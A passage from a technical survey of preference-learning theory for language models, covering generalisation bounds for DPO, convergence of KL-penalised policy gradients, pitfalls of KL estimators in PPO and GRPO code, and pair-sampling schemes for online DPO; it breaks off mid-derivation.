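The assumption concerns the worst possible prompt. Suppose that prompts fall into m topics, each with its own feature direction. A topic that accounts for one prompt in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 training prompts, and if it is absent, the leftover for that topic keeps its full length. An average over new prompts is a less strict measure. With n training prompts, the expected share of new prompts from unseen topics is at most about m/(en), where e is about 2.718. This bound grows with the number of topics, and is 1.5% for 4,096 topics and 100,000 training prompts.

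Li and colleagues also treat the easier case in which the features vary in every direction on average. With enough prompts, θ* is then the only stationary point in the region they consider. Their formula requires around 200 trillion prompts for 4,096 features.

Another assumption limits each prompt to at most d responses with linearly independent features. Language models violate it because they have vastly more responses than features, but the result does not depend on it. The proof uses the assumption to show that the covered directions stay the same during training, which is true anyway because these policies give positive probability to every response that the reference model can produce.

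The simulations use features that span 24 or 32 dimensions and two responses per prompt. With 7 to 22 training prompts and 15,000 test prompts, the gap shrank in line with n^(−1/2), and it also fell as training continued. But n^(−1/2) changes by a factor of only 1.8 over this range, too little to distinguish it from other rates. Even with 22 prompts, about eight of the 32 directions remain untouched on average, so the worst-case leftover has not shrunk at all. The simulations therefore show the average gap falling in a case where the theorem's assumption does not hold. The stochastic theorem's schedule also requires a lot of computation, since Li and colleagues ran 10n⁴ steps, or 2.3 million for 22 prompts.

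### Following DPO through a short run

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) studies a run of DPO that stops long before the loss nears its minimum. The data consist of statements that express a value or its opposite, and each prompt asks whether the model would say the statement. For risk aversion, the preferred answer is yes if the statement is about preferring to play safe and no if it is about enjoying large risks.

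Im and Li track the reward margin r of each pair, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss: β times the log of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. All margins start at zero, and a pair counts as learned once its margin is positive. The theorem assumes that each response is a single token and that training changes only the last layer, which turns the model's final hidden state g(x) into token probabilities. With N pairs and time measured in units of the learning rate, the margins then follow

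dr_j/dt = (β²/N) Σ_i σ(−r_i) a_ij g(x_i)·g(x_j).

The factor a_ij is 2 if pairs i and j have the same preferred and rejected tokens, −2 if the two tokens are reversed, and 0 if the pairs share no token. Training on one pair therefore raises the margin of other pairs with similar hidden states and the same answers. The only factor that changes during training is σ(−r_i), which starts at 1/2 and stays at least 1/4 until the margin reaches log 3. Im and Li stop at that point, which lets them bound every margin's path above and below by straight lines. They note that other preference losses change only the σ(−r_i) factor.

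The theorem represents each of K values by two clusters of hidden states, one for statements that express the value and one for statements that oppose it. The cluster centres are b + c and b − c, where b is common to all the data and c is a unit vector that is orthogonal to b and to the directions of the other values. Each cluster supplies Q training examples, spread around its centre by normal noise with standard deviation v in each of d dimensions. The main conditions are

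v ≤ 1/(32√Q), d ≤ 5Q, and a length of b between 1/4 and 1/2.

Few clusters may share an answer token. Training stops at time K log 3/(5β²), when every training margin lies between 0.027 and 1.1. The share of new pairs with a margin of zero or less is then at most

2KQ² e^(−Q/45).

This bound falls to 5% at about 880 examples per cluster for ten values, about 990 for a hundred, and about 1,110 for a thousand. Im and Li describe this logarithmic growth in K as a scaling law for learning diverse values.

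### Does the scaling law hold?

The numbers above ignore the theorem's failure probability, which is at least

8KQ^(9/4) exp(−Q^(3/4)/256).

For K = 10 and Q = 880, the theorem's bound on the failure probability is more than 100 million, so it guarantees nothing at that sample size. Reducing the bound to 5% takes at least 185,000 examples per cluster, or 3.7 million in total. For large K, another exponential term in the bound makes the required Q grow like (log K)² instead of log K.

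The error bound's dependence on Q is also misleading. Before Im and Li simplify it, the bound has the form 2KQ² e^(−a/v²), where a hardly depends on Q, so for clusters of fixed width, more data makes the bound larger. The simplified bound improves with Q only because the condition v ≤ 1/(32√Q) requires tighter clusters as Q grows. Under the theorem's conditions, the total noise in a hidden state is typically at most 7% of the length of c. If the clusters are this tight, one example from each is enough to classify almost every new statement.

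A standard margin bound from learning theory gives a different answer for the same clusters. Large margins have long been associated with good generalisation in classifiers such as support vector machines, as Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) recall in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. If the margin is a linear function of a pair's features, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new pairs ranked wrongly is at most the share of training pairs with a margin below γ, plus

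2WG/(γ√N) + √(log(1/δ)/(2N)).

Here W and G limit the lengths of the weight vector and the features, respectively, and W and γ are chosen before seeing the data. In the cluster model, the first steps of DPO give every training pair almost the same margin, with WG/γ at most about 1.1√K. Since N = 2KQ, K cancels and the first of the two terms is about 1.6/√Q. For ten values, 1,400 examples per cluster guarantee at most 5% error with 95% confidence, and more values require no more examples per cluster. The logarithmic growth thus seems to come from the method of proof rather than from the learning problem.

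### Experiments with personas

Im and Li tested their assumptions on Llama-3.1-8B with an Anthropic dataset of persona statements. Hidden states for different personas shared a large component. After they subtracted it, the average cosine similarity between personas was close to zero, as the cluster model requires. An extension of the theorem allows personas that are not exactly orthogonal, but only up to a cosine similarity of about 0.003. The experiments also violate the condition on answer tokens, because the questions for every persona call for a yes or a no.

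They then ran DPO on K randomly chosen personas, with K set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. After the same number of steps, training on more personas gave smaller margins on both training pairs and new ones, with either last-layer training or full fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, a linear fit of test error against K had an R² of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.95 for Mistral-7B and 0.99 for Qwen3-8B.

The slower growth of the margins agrees with the theory, in which the stopping time is proportional to K. The rise in test error is harder to interpret because, in the theorem, runs stop later when K is larger, whereas a fixed number of steps leaves the runs with more personas at an earlier stage of learning. Some of their extra error may come from too little training.

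The experiments and the theorem also leave out disagreement, since each value has its own statements and no two people give opposite answers to the same question. Learning K values in this sense is closer to learning K topics. The problem is harder when types of users disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows that even with feedback from every type, no direct loss is both sample-efficient and certain to find the optimal policy as data accumulate.

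### What preference accuracy leaves out

A positive margin means that DPO has raised the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference model, but the rejected response may still be more likely. At the stopping time the margin is at most log 3, which multiplies the odds by at most 3^(1/β), or 9 at β = 0.5 and about 59,000 at β = 0.1. The guaranteed minimum margin of 0.027 raises the odds by only 32% at β = 0.1, so a rejected response that was originally twice as likely as the preferred one could remain more likely.

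Ranking more pairs of responses correctly does not always improve what the model writes. Chittepu and colleagues paired up preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models have scored every response. They used the scores to identify the stronger preference in each pair, and trained models with a variant of DPO to give the stronger one a larger margin. They tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. With Llama-3.2-3B, giving every preference equal representation raised test accuracy about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline. Choosing the comparisons at random made strong preferences more frequent in the data and gave lower accuracy but better generated responses. They explain that a model can gain accuracy on weak preferences while losing it on strong ones. Any bound on preference accuracy has this limitation, because it counts an error on a nearly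 even choice the same as an error on an obvious one.

### The role of β, and full transformers

In the theory of Li and colleagues, a large β makes generalisation easier because it keeps the policy random enough for the features to vary. The generalisation gap from the shorter argument is also proportional to 1/β. In Im and Li's analysis, β affects how long training takes and how much the odds change, but it cancels from the error bound. The short training run itself keeps the margins small. Their result therefore gives no reason to expect a stronger penalty to improve preference accuracy on new pairs.

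Li and colleagues assume that the features are fixed, which is the first of their assumptions to fail in a full transformer. Once the features change during training, the gradient formula no longer holds, and the network may have no single setting of its weights that is optimal for every prompt. Improving the policy on one prompt can then worsen it on another, and two runs on slightly different data may diverge from each other, as in the usual non-convex theory. For very small weight changes, the log ratio between the new and old policies is approximately linear in those changes, so the theory might still describe the start of training. The theory would then involve billions of features and require the true reward to be linear in them.

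Im and Li's theorem is restrictive even for a frozen network, because it requires extremely tight clusters and one-token answers. Their full fine-tuning runs suggest that margins grow more slowly with more values even when features are not fixed. For longer responses, they derive an equation for each token's reward, but it contains the model's current token probabilities, which change throughout training, and they prove no error bound.

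## Convergence of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

If a policy has a separate parameter for every possible response and training uses exact gradients, gradient ascent on the KL-penalised objective converges to the closed-form optimum, and the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. That factor depends on the probability of the rarest response, which is so small in language models that the guarantee is of no practical use. Real training also estimates gradients from samples, and some widely used code estimates the gradient of a different penalty.

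Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the policy, raise the probability of those that score above average and lower the probability of the others. The best-known methods for language models are PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several responses to the same prompt.

### The result for a table of probabilities

Suppose a prompt has K possible responses and the policy stores a number θ(y), called a logit, for each one, with π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). Even in this setting, known as the tabular case, the objective is not concave in the logits, so standard optimisation theory does not guarantee that gradient ascent finds the maximum.

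Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that it does, both for plain reward and for reward plus an entropy bonus. An entropy bonus is a reverse KL penalty with a uniform reference model. Any other reference only adds β log π_ref(y) to the reward, so the main step of the proof carries over. Define the error of each response as

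z(y) = βθ(y) − r(y) − β log π_ref(y),

and subtract a constant so that the errors sum to zero. By the closed form, every error is zero exactly when π = π_opt. A gradient step of size η changes z(y) to

z(y) − βη π(y) (z(y) − E_π[z]).

Each response's correction is proportional to its own probability. If π_min is the smallest probability and βη is at most 1, the length of the vector z therefore shrinks at least by the factor

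1 − βη π_min.

Mei and colleagues also show that π_min stays above a positive constant throughout training, because the penalised optimum gives every response some probability. The error therefore shrinks geometrically, which is called linear convergence in optimisation.

In the earlier three-response example, near the optimum and with βη = 1, this factor reduces the error tenfold in about 7 steps at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the rarest response has a probability of only 0.0003, and the bound gives about 7,300 steps for the same reduction, fairly close to the exact figure of about 4,900.

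Without a penalty, the gap shrinks only at a rate of 1/t after t steps and is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best responses. A penalty therefore speeds up convergence even with exact gradients, where exploration plays no part, although it also changes the optimum. Mei and colleagues suggest training with the penalty and then switching it off to recover the unpenalised optimum, but the first stage can take on the order of e^(1/β) steps, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

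Without a penalty, the speed of convergence depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Mei and colleagues tested gradient ascent on three responses with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. With starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, it took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second response. That response also scored above average, and it received a larger update than the best one because it started five times as likely.

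### Why the constant is useless for whole responses

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of length 100, so the least likely one has probability at most about 10^(−470). Even with βη = 1, the error is only guaranteed to fall by a factor of e within about 10^470 steps.

An error of z on a response of probability p adds only about pz²/(2β) to the suboptimality gap, so the rarest response hardly matters. But in a language model every response is rare. If the model has one nat of uncertainty per token, a typical response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10^(−43), and a table has to correct each such response separately.

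Treating each token as a separate action does not remove the difficulty. Every unfinished response then counts as a state, and Mei and colleagues' theorem for tasks with many steps requires training to start from every state with positive probability, but chatbot training starts only from prompts. For unpenalised training on such tasks, the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that even bringing the gap below a constant can take exponential time or longer. This happens when the best action's probability gets close to zero.

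In the tabular case, the natural policy gradient would remove the dependence on π_min by rescaling the gradient so that every error shrinks by the same factor, 1 − βη, however rare the response. For a network with P weights, this update requires inverting a P × P matrix, which has about 5 × 10^19 entries when P is 7 billion.

A more promising way around this problem is to use the fact that networks do not store responses separately. If many responses share a feature, such as politeness, then training on a few of them changes the probability of all of them. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves linear convergence for policies whose logits are linear in known features, even with infinitely many possible actions. In one of the paper's two cases, the constant depends on the covariance of the features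 under the policy, which also controlled the rates for linear rewards in the previous section. This constant can be moderate even if every response is extremely improbable.

The proof assumes realisability, meaning that the long-run value of each action, including the entropy term, is linear in the features up to a baseline that depends only on the state. It also assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps, and features that stay fixed during training.

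### When all samples receive the same reward

Exact gradients can themselves be tiny far from the optimum. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the expected reward on one prompt has length at most

6 L γ s^(2/3),

where L is the response length, γ limits how strongly the weights affect the logits, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a policy that always gives equally bad answers receives almost no gradient.

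Only differences in reward between likely responses contribute to the gradient, E_π[(r − E_π[r]) ∇log π]. Because the contributions of different tokens to ∇log π are uncorrelated, applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the stronger bound γ√L s. For L = 500 and s = 0.01, this is 0.22γ, compared with 139γ from the published theorem.

A KL penalty does not help at the start of training, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers correctly with probability one in a million, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy answers correctly 99.8% of the time. But the initial gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is only 0.000001, and gradient ascent with a step size of 1 would need roughly half a million steps before correct answers became common. If the gradient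 were estimated from samples, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight responses would contain a correct answer.

Optimisers such as Adam do not solve the problem, because they rescale the update for a whole batch, and prompts with varied rewards still dominate it. Three of the seven datasets in GRUE, a benchmark for this kind of training, contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. Reinforcement learning raised the reward on these prompts only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty because its gradient need not vanish while the model is still far from the example answers. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. This is a reason, besides fluency, to start from a supervised model.

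### What this means for choosing a reward model

Developers usually rate reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. This measure ignores the spread of the scores, on which the gradient depends. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that raising the expected reward by any fixed amount takes time of at least order v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the learned reward under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The bound covers the KL-penalised objective and any network that generates text token by token, whether one measures progress by the learned reward or the true one.

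In the tabular case, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make progress arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can allow fast progress if it scores one good response much higher than the rest. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, against seven rewards: a large reward model standing in for the truth, five learned imitations of it, and a version of the true reward with the same ranking but compressed scores. Among the six rewards other than the true one, the increase in true reward after one pass over the prompts had these correlations with the properties of each reward:

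| Property of the reward | Correlation with the increase in true reward |
|---|---|
| Variance under the initial policy | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from other models | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations come from only six points, and the compressed reward, which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with slow progress, helps explain them. A more informative result is that, in the first passes, training on some learned rewards raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training this advantage faded, and in some runs the true reward fell, which is the overoptimisation described earlier. In a second experiment, which used public reward models, the model with the highest variance was inaccurate and did not produce the highest true reward.

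Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold, but it would also change the optimum, just as dividing β by ten would. Razin and colleagues therefore put rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

GRPO makes such a change automatically, because it divides each reward by the standard deviation s of the rewards for the same prompt but does not rescale the KL term. With large groups, this amounts to using a penalty of βs instead of β on that prompt. Prompts with little variation in reward therefore get a larger gradient and a weaker penalty. If all the sampled rewards are equal, the gradient is still zero.

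### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training code has three common ways to estimate the KL penalty from sampled responses, and it can either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. Both the estimator and its position matter, because the weights affect an average over the policy's responses in two ways:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[k ∇log π] + E_π[∇k].

The first term comes from changes in how likely the policy is to give each response, and the second from changes in the estimate k for a fixed response. Subtracting k from the reward as a fixed number produces only the first term. Adding k to the loss produces only the second, because automatic differentiation does not include the effect of the weights on sampling.

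For a response treated as a single action, the results are:

| Estimator | Formula | Is its average the KL divergence? | Penalty if used in the reward | Penalty if used in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log(π/π_ref) | yes | reverse KL | none |
| k2 | ½ (log(π/π_ref))² | no | biased | reverse KL |
| k3 | log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1 | yes | reverse KL minus forward KL | forward KL |

Only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss give the intended gradient. Although k1 is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, putting it in the loss adds ∇log π to the gradient, a term that averages to zero and does not depend on the reference model. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, make the same point with a family of estimators, log(π/π_ref) + λ(π_ref/π − 1). These have the same average value for every λ, but using one in the loss penalises λ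 times the forward KL divergence.

The usual implementation of GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so for single actions it converges to the forward KL optimum given earlier. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, that policy has an average reward of 0.91 instead of 0.99. Neither more training nor more samples will reduce its gap of 0.033 on the intended objective. In a tabular simulation by Tang and Munos, larger samples brought the policy trained with k3 in the loss closer to the forward KL optimum but not to the intended one.

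Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the factors that multiply ∇log π in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*. The factor is log(π/π_ref) with the correct penalty and 1 − π_ref/π with k3 in the loss. The two agree when the policy is near the reference. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as the reference does, the correct factor is 6.9 but the k3 factor is only 0.999. If the response is 1,000 times less likely, the factors are −6.9 and −999. The k3 penalty therefore only weakly discourages responses that the policy overuses, and it can cause a very large update when the policy happens to sample a response that it makes much less likely than the reference does.

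Using k3 in the reward is worse. Since k3 is never negative, it also penalises responses that have become less likely than under the reference model, making them rarer still. The corresponding objective has no maximum, because a policy can increase forward KL without limit by moving probability away from responses that the reference model gives.

When responses have many tokens, code that adds a per-token estimate to the loss ignores how an early token affects the divergence at later ones. Even k2 then gives only part of the gradient. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward for whole responses, but this equivalence does not hold for token-by-token losses. The correct update multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log ratios from that token onwards. Using k3 in the loss gives a forward KL term for each token, averaged over prefixes sampled from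 the policy instead of the reference. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting update is not the gradient of any known divergence between whole responses, so the closed form for single actions no longer describes the final policy.

Some recent work corrects the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an option in verl, an open-source training library, to report the value of k3 but use the gradient of k2. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) derives corrected losses for both forward and reverse KL.

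### Experiments with the estimators

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. They tested the k1 and k3 estimators in both positions, with β from 0.05 to 1.

With k3 in the reward, training collapsed completely or partially at every β. With k1 in the loss, it was unstable at several values of β, and for Llama at all but one. Such instability is plausible for a term that adds only noise. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at β = 0.5, where k1 in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from no penalty.

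Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the correct version, k1 in the reward, scored higher by these relative amounts:

| Model | Mathematics tests | University physics, chemistry and biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These gains may not come from the correct gradient itself. Smaller values of β also gave better scores, and the same β can constrain the policy more under one penalty than under the other. Shah and colleagues found that the models trained with k3 in the loss had a lower forward KL divergence from the original model, so the correct version may have scored higher partly because it allowed more change. They say their measurements do not explain the difference.

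A better test keeps the same estimator and changes only where it is applied. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. At β = 0.1, Qwen trained this way outperformed Qwen trained with k3 in the loss alone, and it had the best scores of all on the science tests.

Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with this finding about the strength of k3, although they appear to show the opposite. When they compared k2 and k3 in the loss, k3 let the policy's probabilities move further from the reference model's. But they measured the difference on the policy's own responses, where the k3 penalty levels off, while forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, which k3 strongly protects from losing probability.

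None of these experiments shows that a penalty is necessary. In a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, Shah and colleagues got the best results with no penalty. Checking answers removes the risk of an unreliable reward, and the benchmarks did not measure whether the model kept its other behaviour.

### From the theorems to PPO and GRPO

The tabular theorem assumes exact gradients. With sampled gradients and a constant step size, the policy ends up fluctuating around the optimum. In Tang and Munos's simulation, the remaining divergence depended on the number of samples per step.

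Large training runs also learn from responses that an older version of the policy generated, since waiting for fresh ones leaves hardware idle. None of the four set-ups that Shah and colleagues tested has an unbiased gradient in this case. The standard correction weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. But this ratio is a product over tokens, as in the coverage coefficient, so a few long responses can dominate the update. Weighting each token separately is more stable but does not give the gradient for whole responses. GRPO code usually leaves the KL term unweighted. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study which weights each version of the penalty needs for an exact gradient.

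When samples come from an older policy, k1 in the loss also has a systematic effect, whereas with fresh samples it only adds noise. Without importance weighting, it lowers the probability of whatever the older policy wrote. Shah and colleagues found that training was less stable off-policy with either k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. On arithmetic puzzles with β = 0.005 and heavily delayed samples, training was also unstable with no penalty, but either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it, so a biased penalty was better than none in this setting.

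PPO uses clipping to limit the error from old samples. Once the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one moves beyond 1 ± δ in the direction that increases the objective, the response stops contributing to the gradient. The 2023 paper by Razin and colleagues bounds the difference between PPO's gradient and the true reward gradient by 12Lγ/δ times the total variation distance between the old and new policies. The difference is zero at the start of each round of updates, but for L = 500 and δ = 0.2 the multiplier is 30,000γ, so the bound soon stops being informative.

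Theorems also differ in which policy they apply to. The tabular rate holds for the last policy, whereas results for general non-concave objectives, like the rates for linear rewards in the previous section, usually concern the policy with the smallest gradient. A small gradient is weak evidence that training has succeeded. In the one-in-a-million example, treated as a table with two responses, the untrained model already has a gradient of length 0.0000014, although its gap is 0.31.

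Finally, some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds, each trained to its optimum, lead to the optimum for a penalty of β/k. In the three-response example, five rounds at β = 0.5 end at the policy for β = 0.1, which almost never gives the worst response. In the paper's experiments, the learned reward followed this rule, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a smaller β. The difference must come from the path that training takes, because the two optima are the same.

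## Convergence of direct preference optimisation

Gradient descent on the DPO loss converges geometrically if the policy's log probabilities are linear in known features and its weights stay within a fixed bound. Reinforcement learning has no guarantee this simple, because the responses it learns from change with the policy. How fast DPO converges depends on which pairs of responses it trains on, and the newer results concern ways of choosing those pairs or replacing them during training.

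### Fixed pairs and a logistic loss

In reinforcement learning, a response affects the gradient in proportion to its probability under the current policy. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem where this makes convergence very slow. The starting model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6, but exact gradient ascent drives that probability down to order e^(−c/√ε), for some constant c, while the average reward rises. Gradient ascent then needs exponentially many steps to bring the optimality gap below ε. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not help, because it has to be weak to allow a gap of ε, and a weak penalty strongly counteracts this decline only once the probability of the best response is close to zero.

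DPO trains on fixed pairs and weights each pair's gradient in proportion to σ(−m), where the margin m is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. All margins start at zero, so every pair starts with the same weight, even a pair whose preferred response the policy would write only once in a million attempts.

The loss also has a simpler shape. Suppose π_θ(y | x) is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)), with features φ of length at most 1. The normalising sum is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, and the margin of pair i is

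m_i = β(θ·v_i − j_i),

where v_i is the difference between the two responses' features and j_i is the log ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. The average of −log σ(m_i) is then the loss of an ordinary logistic regression, which is convex. The KL-penalised reward, by contrast, is not concave in the logits even in the tabular case.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

Convexity alone does not give a geometric rate, because a convex function can be very flat near its minimum. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition rules this out by requiring a large gradient wherever the loss ℒ is far above its minimum:

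½‖∇ℒ(θ)‖² ≥ μ(ℒ(θ) − ℒ_min), for some μ > 0.

If the gradient also changes by at most S per unit change in the weights, a gradient step of size 1/S lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℒ‖²/(2S). By the PL condition, this decrease is at least μ/S times the excess loss, so each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − μ/S.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, apply this idea to DPO with log-linear policies. Their algorithm is projected gradient descent: after each step, it moves the weights back into a ball of radius B if they have left it. They state that after t steps the squared distance to the best weights, measured along the directions that the data cover, is at most of order

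(1/β)(1 − β/n)^t

for n preference pairs. If this were the true rate, doubling the dataset would double the number of steps.

The published proof has a gap. It bounds the squared length of the average gradient from below using the squared lengths of the individual pairs' gradients, but gradients that point in different directions can cancel, and at a minimum inside the ball they cancel completely.

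The second derivatives, which Nika and colleagues also compute, give a sound argument. The curvature of the loss is β² times the average of σ′(m_i) v_i v_iᵀ, where σ′ = σ(1 − σ) is the slope of the logistic function. This slope is at most 1/4, and at least σ′(M) if no margin exceeds M in size. Let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the average of v_i v_iᵀ, leaving out zeros. The PL condition then holds with μ = β²σ′(M)λ_min, while S = β²λ_max/4. Both contain β², which cancels, and the factor per step is

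1 − 4σ′(M) λ_min/λ_max.

The number of pairs no longer appears. If the data cover every direction, the squared distance to the best weights in the ball shrinks by the same factor, because projection onto a ball never increases the distance to a point inside it.

### How the constants grow

The main weakness of the result is its dependence on σ′(M), which shrinks like e^(−M) as the largest possible margin M grows. If the weights have length at most B and the reference log ratios have size at most j, then M = β(2B + j). The table assumes that the data cover all directions equally.

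| β | Weight bound B | Largest log ratio j | Largest margin M | Steps to cut the squared distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 85 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 85 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 13,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 280 million |

A log ratio of 40 is not unusual for whole responses, since at one nat per token a response is e^40 times less likely than one 40 tokens shorter. The constants that Nika and colleagues publish are worse, shrinking roughly like e^(−12βB) in the weight bound instead of e^(−2βB).

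These figures are pessimistic in two ways. If the reference model is log-linear, one can centre the ball on its weights instead of on zero, and the log ratios drop out. A larger β also need not slow training, since the best weights then lie closer to the reference. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the ideal margins are at most 1 for any β.

For comparison, the same paper gives a geometric rate for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, using a form of natural policy gradient. Unlike the DPO rate, this rate depends on the number of possible responses, Y, because its exponent contains a factor of (1/Y) exp(−1/β − 4(B + 1/β)√Y). With only 100 responses, B = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 10^(−197).

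### Choosing which pairs to compare

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how the choice of response pairs affects the convergence rate. They consider a policy with a separate logit for each response, in a setting with rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients. They measure error as the difference between the true reward gap of two responses and the gap implied by the policy's log ratios.

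If both responses are sampled uniformly at random, the largest error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. Near the optimum, a pair whose rewards differ by d contributes its error multiplied by σ′(d) to the gradient. Pairs with very unequal rewards therefore receive corrections that are too small, and no single learning rate suits every pair.

Convergence becomes quadratic if each pair is sampled in proportion to 1/σ′(d) = 2 + e^d + e^(−d), where d is the difference in reward between the two responses. Uniform pairs supply the constant 2, and the exponentials come from drawing one response with probability proportional to e^r and the other with probability proportional to e^(−r). This sampling removes the part of the error that is linear in the previous error and leaves only a squared term, which gives a bound of 0.5^(2^T − 1). Because the true reward is unknown during training, a second version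 replaces r with β log(π/π_ref) from the current policy and has a bound of 0.611^(2^T − 1).

The following numbers are for three responses with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, at the learning rate from the theorems. They don't depend on β or the reference model.

| Step | Uniform pairs | Mixed, using the reward | Mixed, using the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.13 | 0.057 |
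| 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0030 | 0.00055 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0000016 | 0.00000005 |
| 4 | 0.00023 | below 10^(−12) | below 10^(−15) |

At each step, uniform sampling removes about five sixths of the error, while the mixed samplers roughly double the number of correct digits. Shi and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly on a similar three-response problem.

Noise removes most of this advantage. If the gradient noise, suitably scaled, has size s below 1/576, the mixed samplers reach a typical error of at most 14s in about log(1/s) steps. The policy-based version needs an extra rule that rejects some pairs. Shi and colleagues do not prove a corresponding guarantee for uniform sampling, but they also do not prove that it fails.

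### The mixed sampler on language models

Tokens drawn uniformly at random from a language model's vocabulary form gibberish, so the practical method replaces the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy. In some response pairs, both responses come from that policy. In the others, one response comes from a distribution that exaggerates the policy's changes from the reference model, and the other comes from a distribution halfway between the two models. The code approximates these two distributions by mixing the models' token scores.

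Shi and colleagues trained for three rounds on two sets of prompts, with a reward model supplying the preferences. These are the percentages of test prompts on which the final model beat the reference model:

| Source of the pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Current policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| One response from each | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7 | 84.4 |

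The largest gain comes from switching to the current policy. The theory does not explain this gain because it treats the first two rows as versions of the same uniform sampler. The mixed sampler beats the best alternative by 2.0 points on Safe-RLHF and by 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, where its standard deviation over three runs was 1.7. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the experiment cannot detect overoptimisation of that reward.

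### When each round improves the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) better explains why sampling from the current policy succeeds. Each round of its algorithm samples n pairs from the current policy, has them labelled, and minimises the DPO loss on the new pairs, keeping the original reference model throughout. A policy closer to the optimum produces more informative pairs, which bring the next policy even closer.

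The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a log-linear policy class that contains π_opt, with weights at most R from the reference. Under π_opt, the features must have variance at least λ in every direction. Coverage here compares feature variances instead of probabilities. Let C(r) be the worst coverage of π_opt by any policy whose weights are within r of the optimal ones. It is at most e^(2r), and the theorem also limits how irregularly it can grow. If the weights are within r_k of the optimum before a round, then with high probability they are afterwards within r_(k+1), where, ignoring logarithms,

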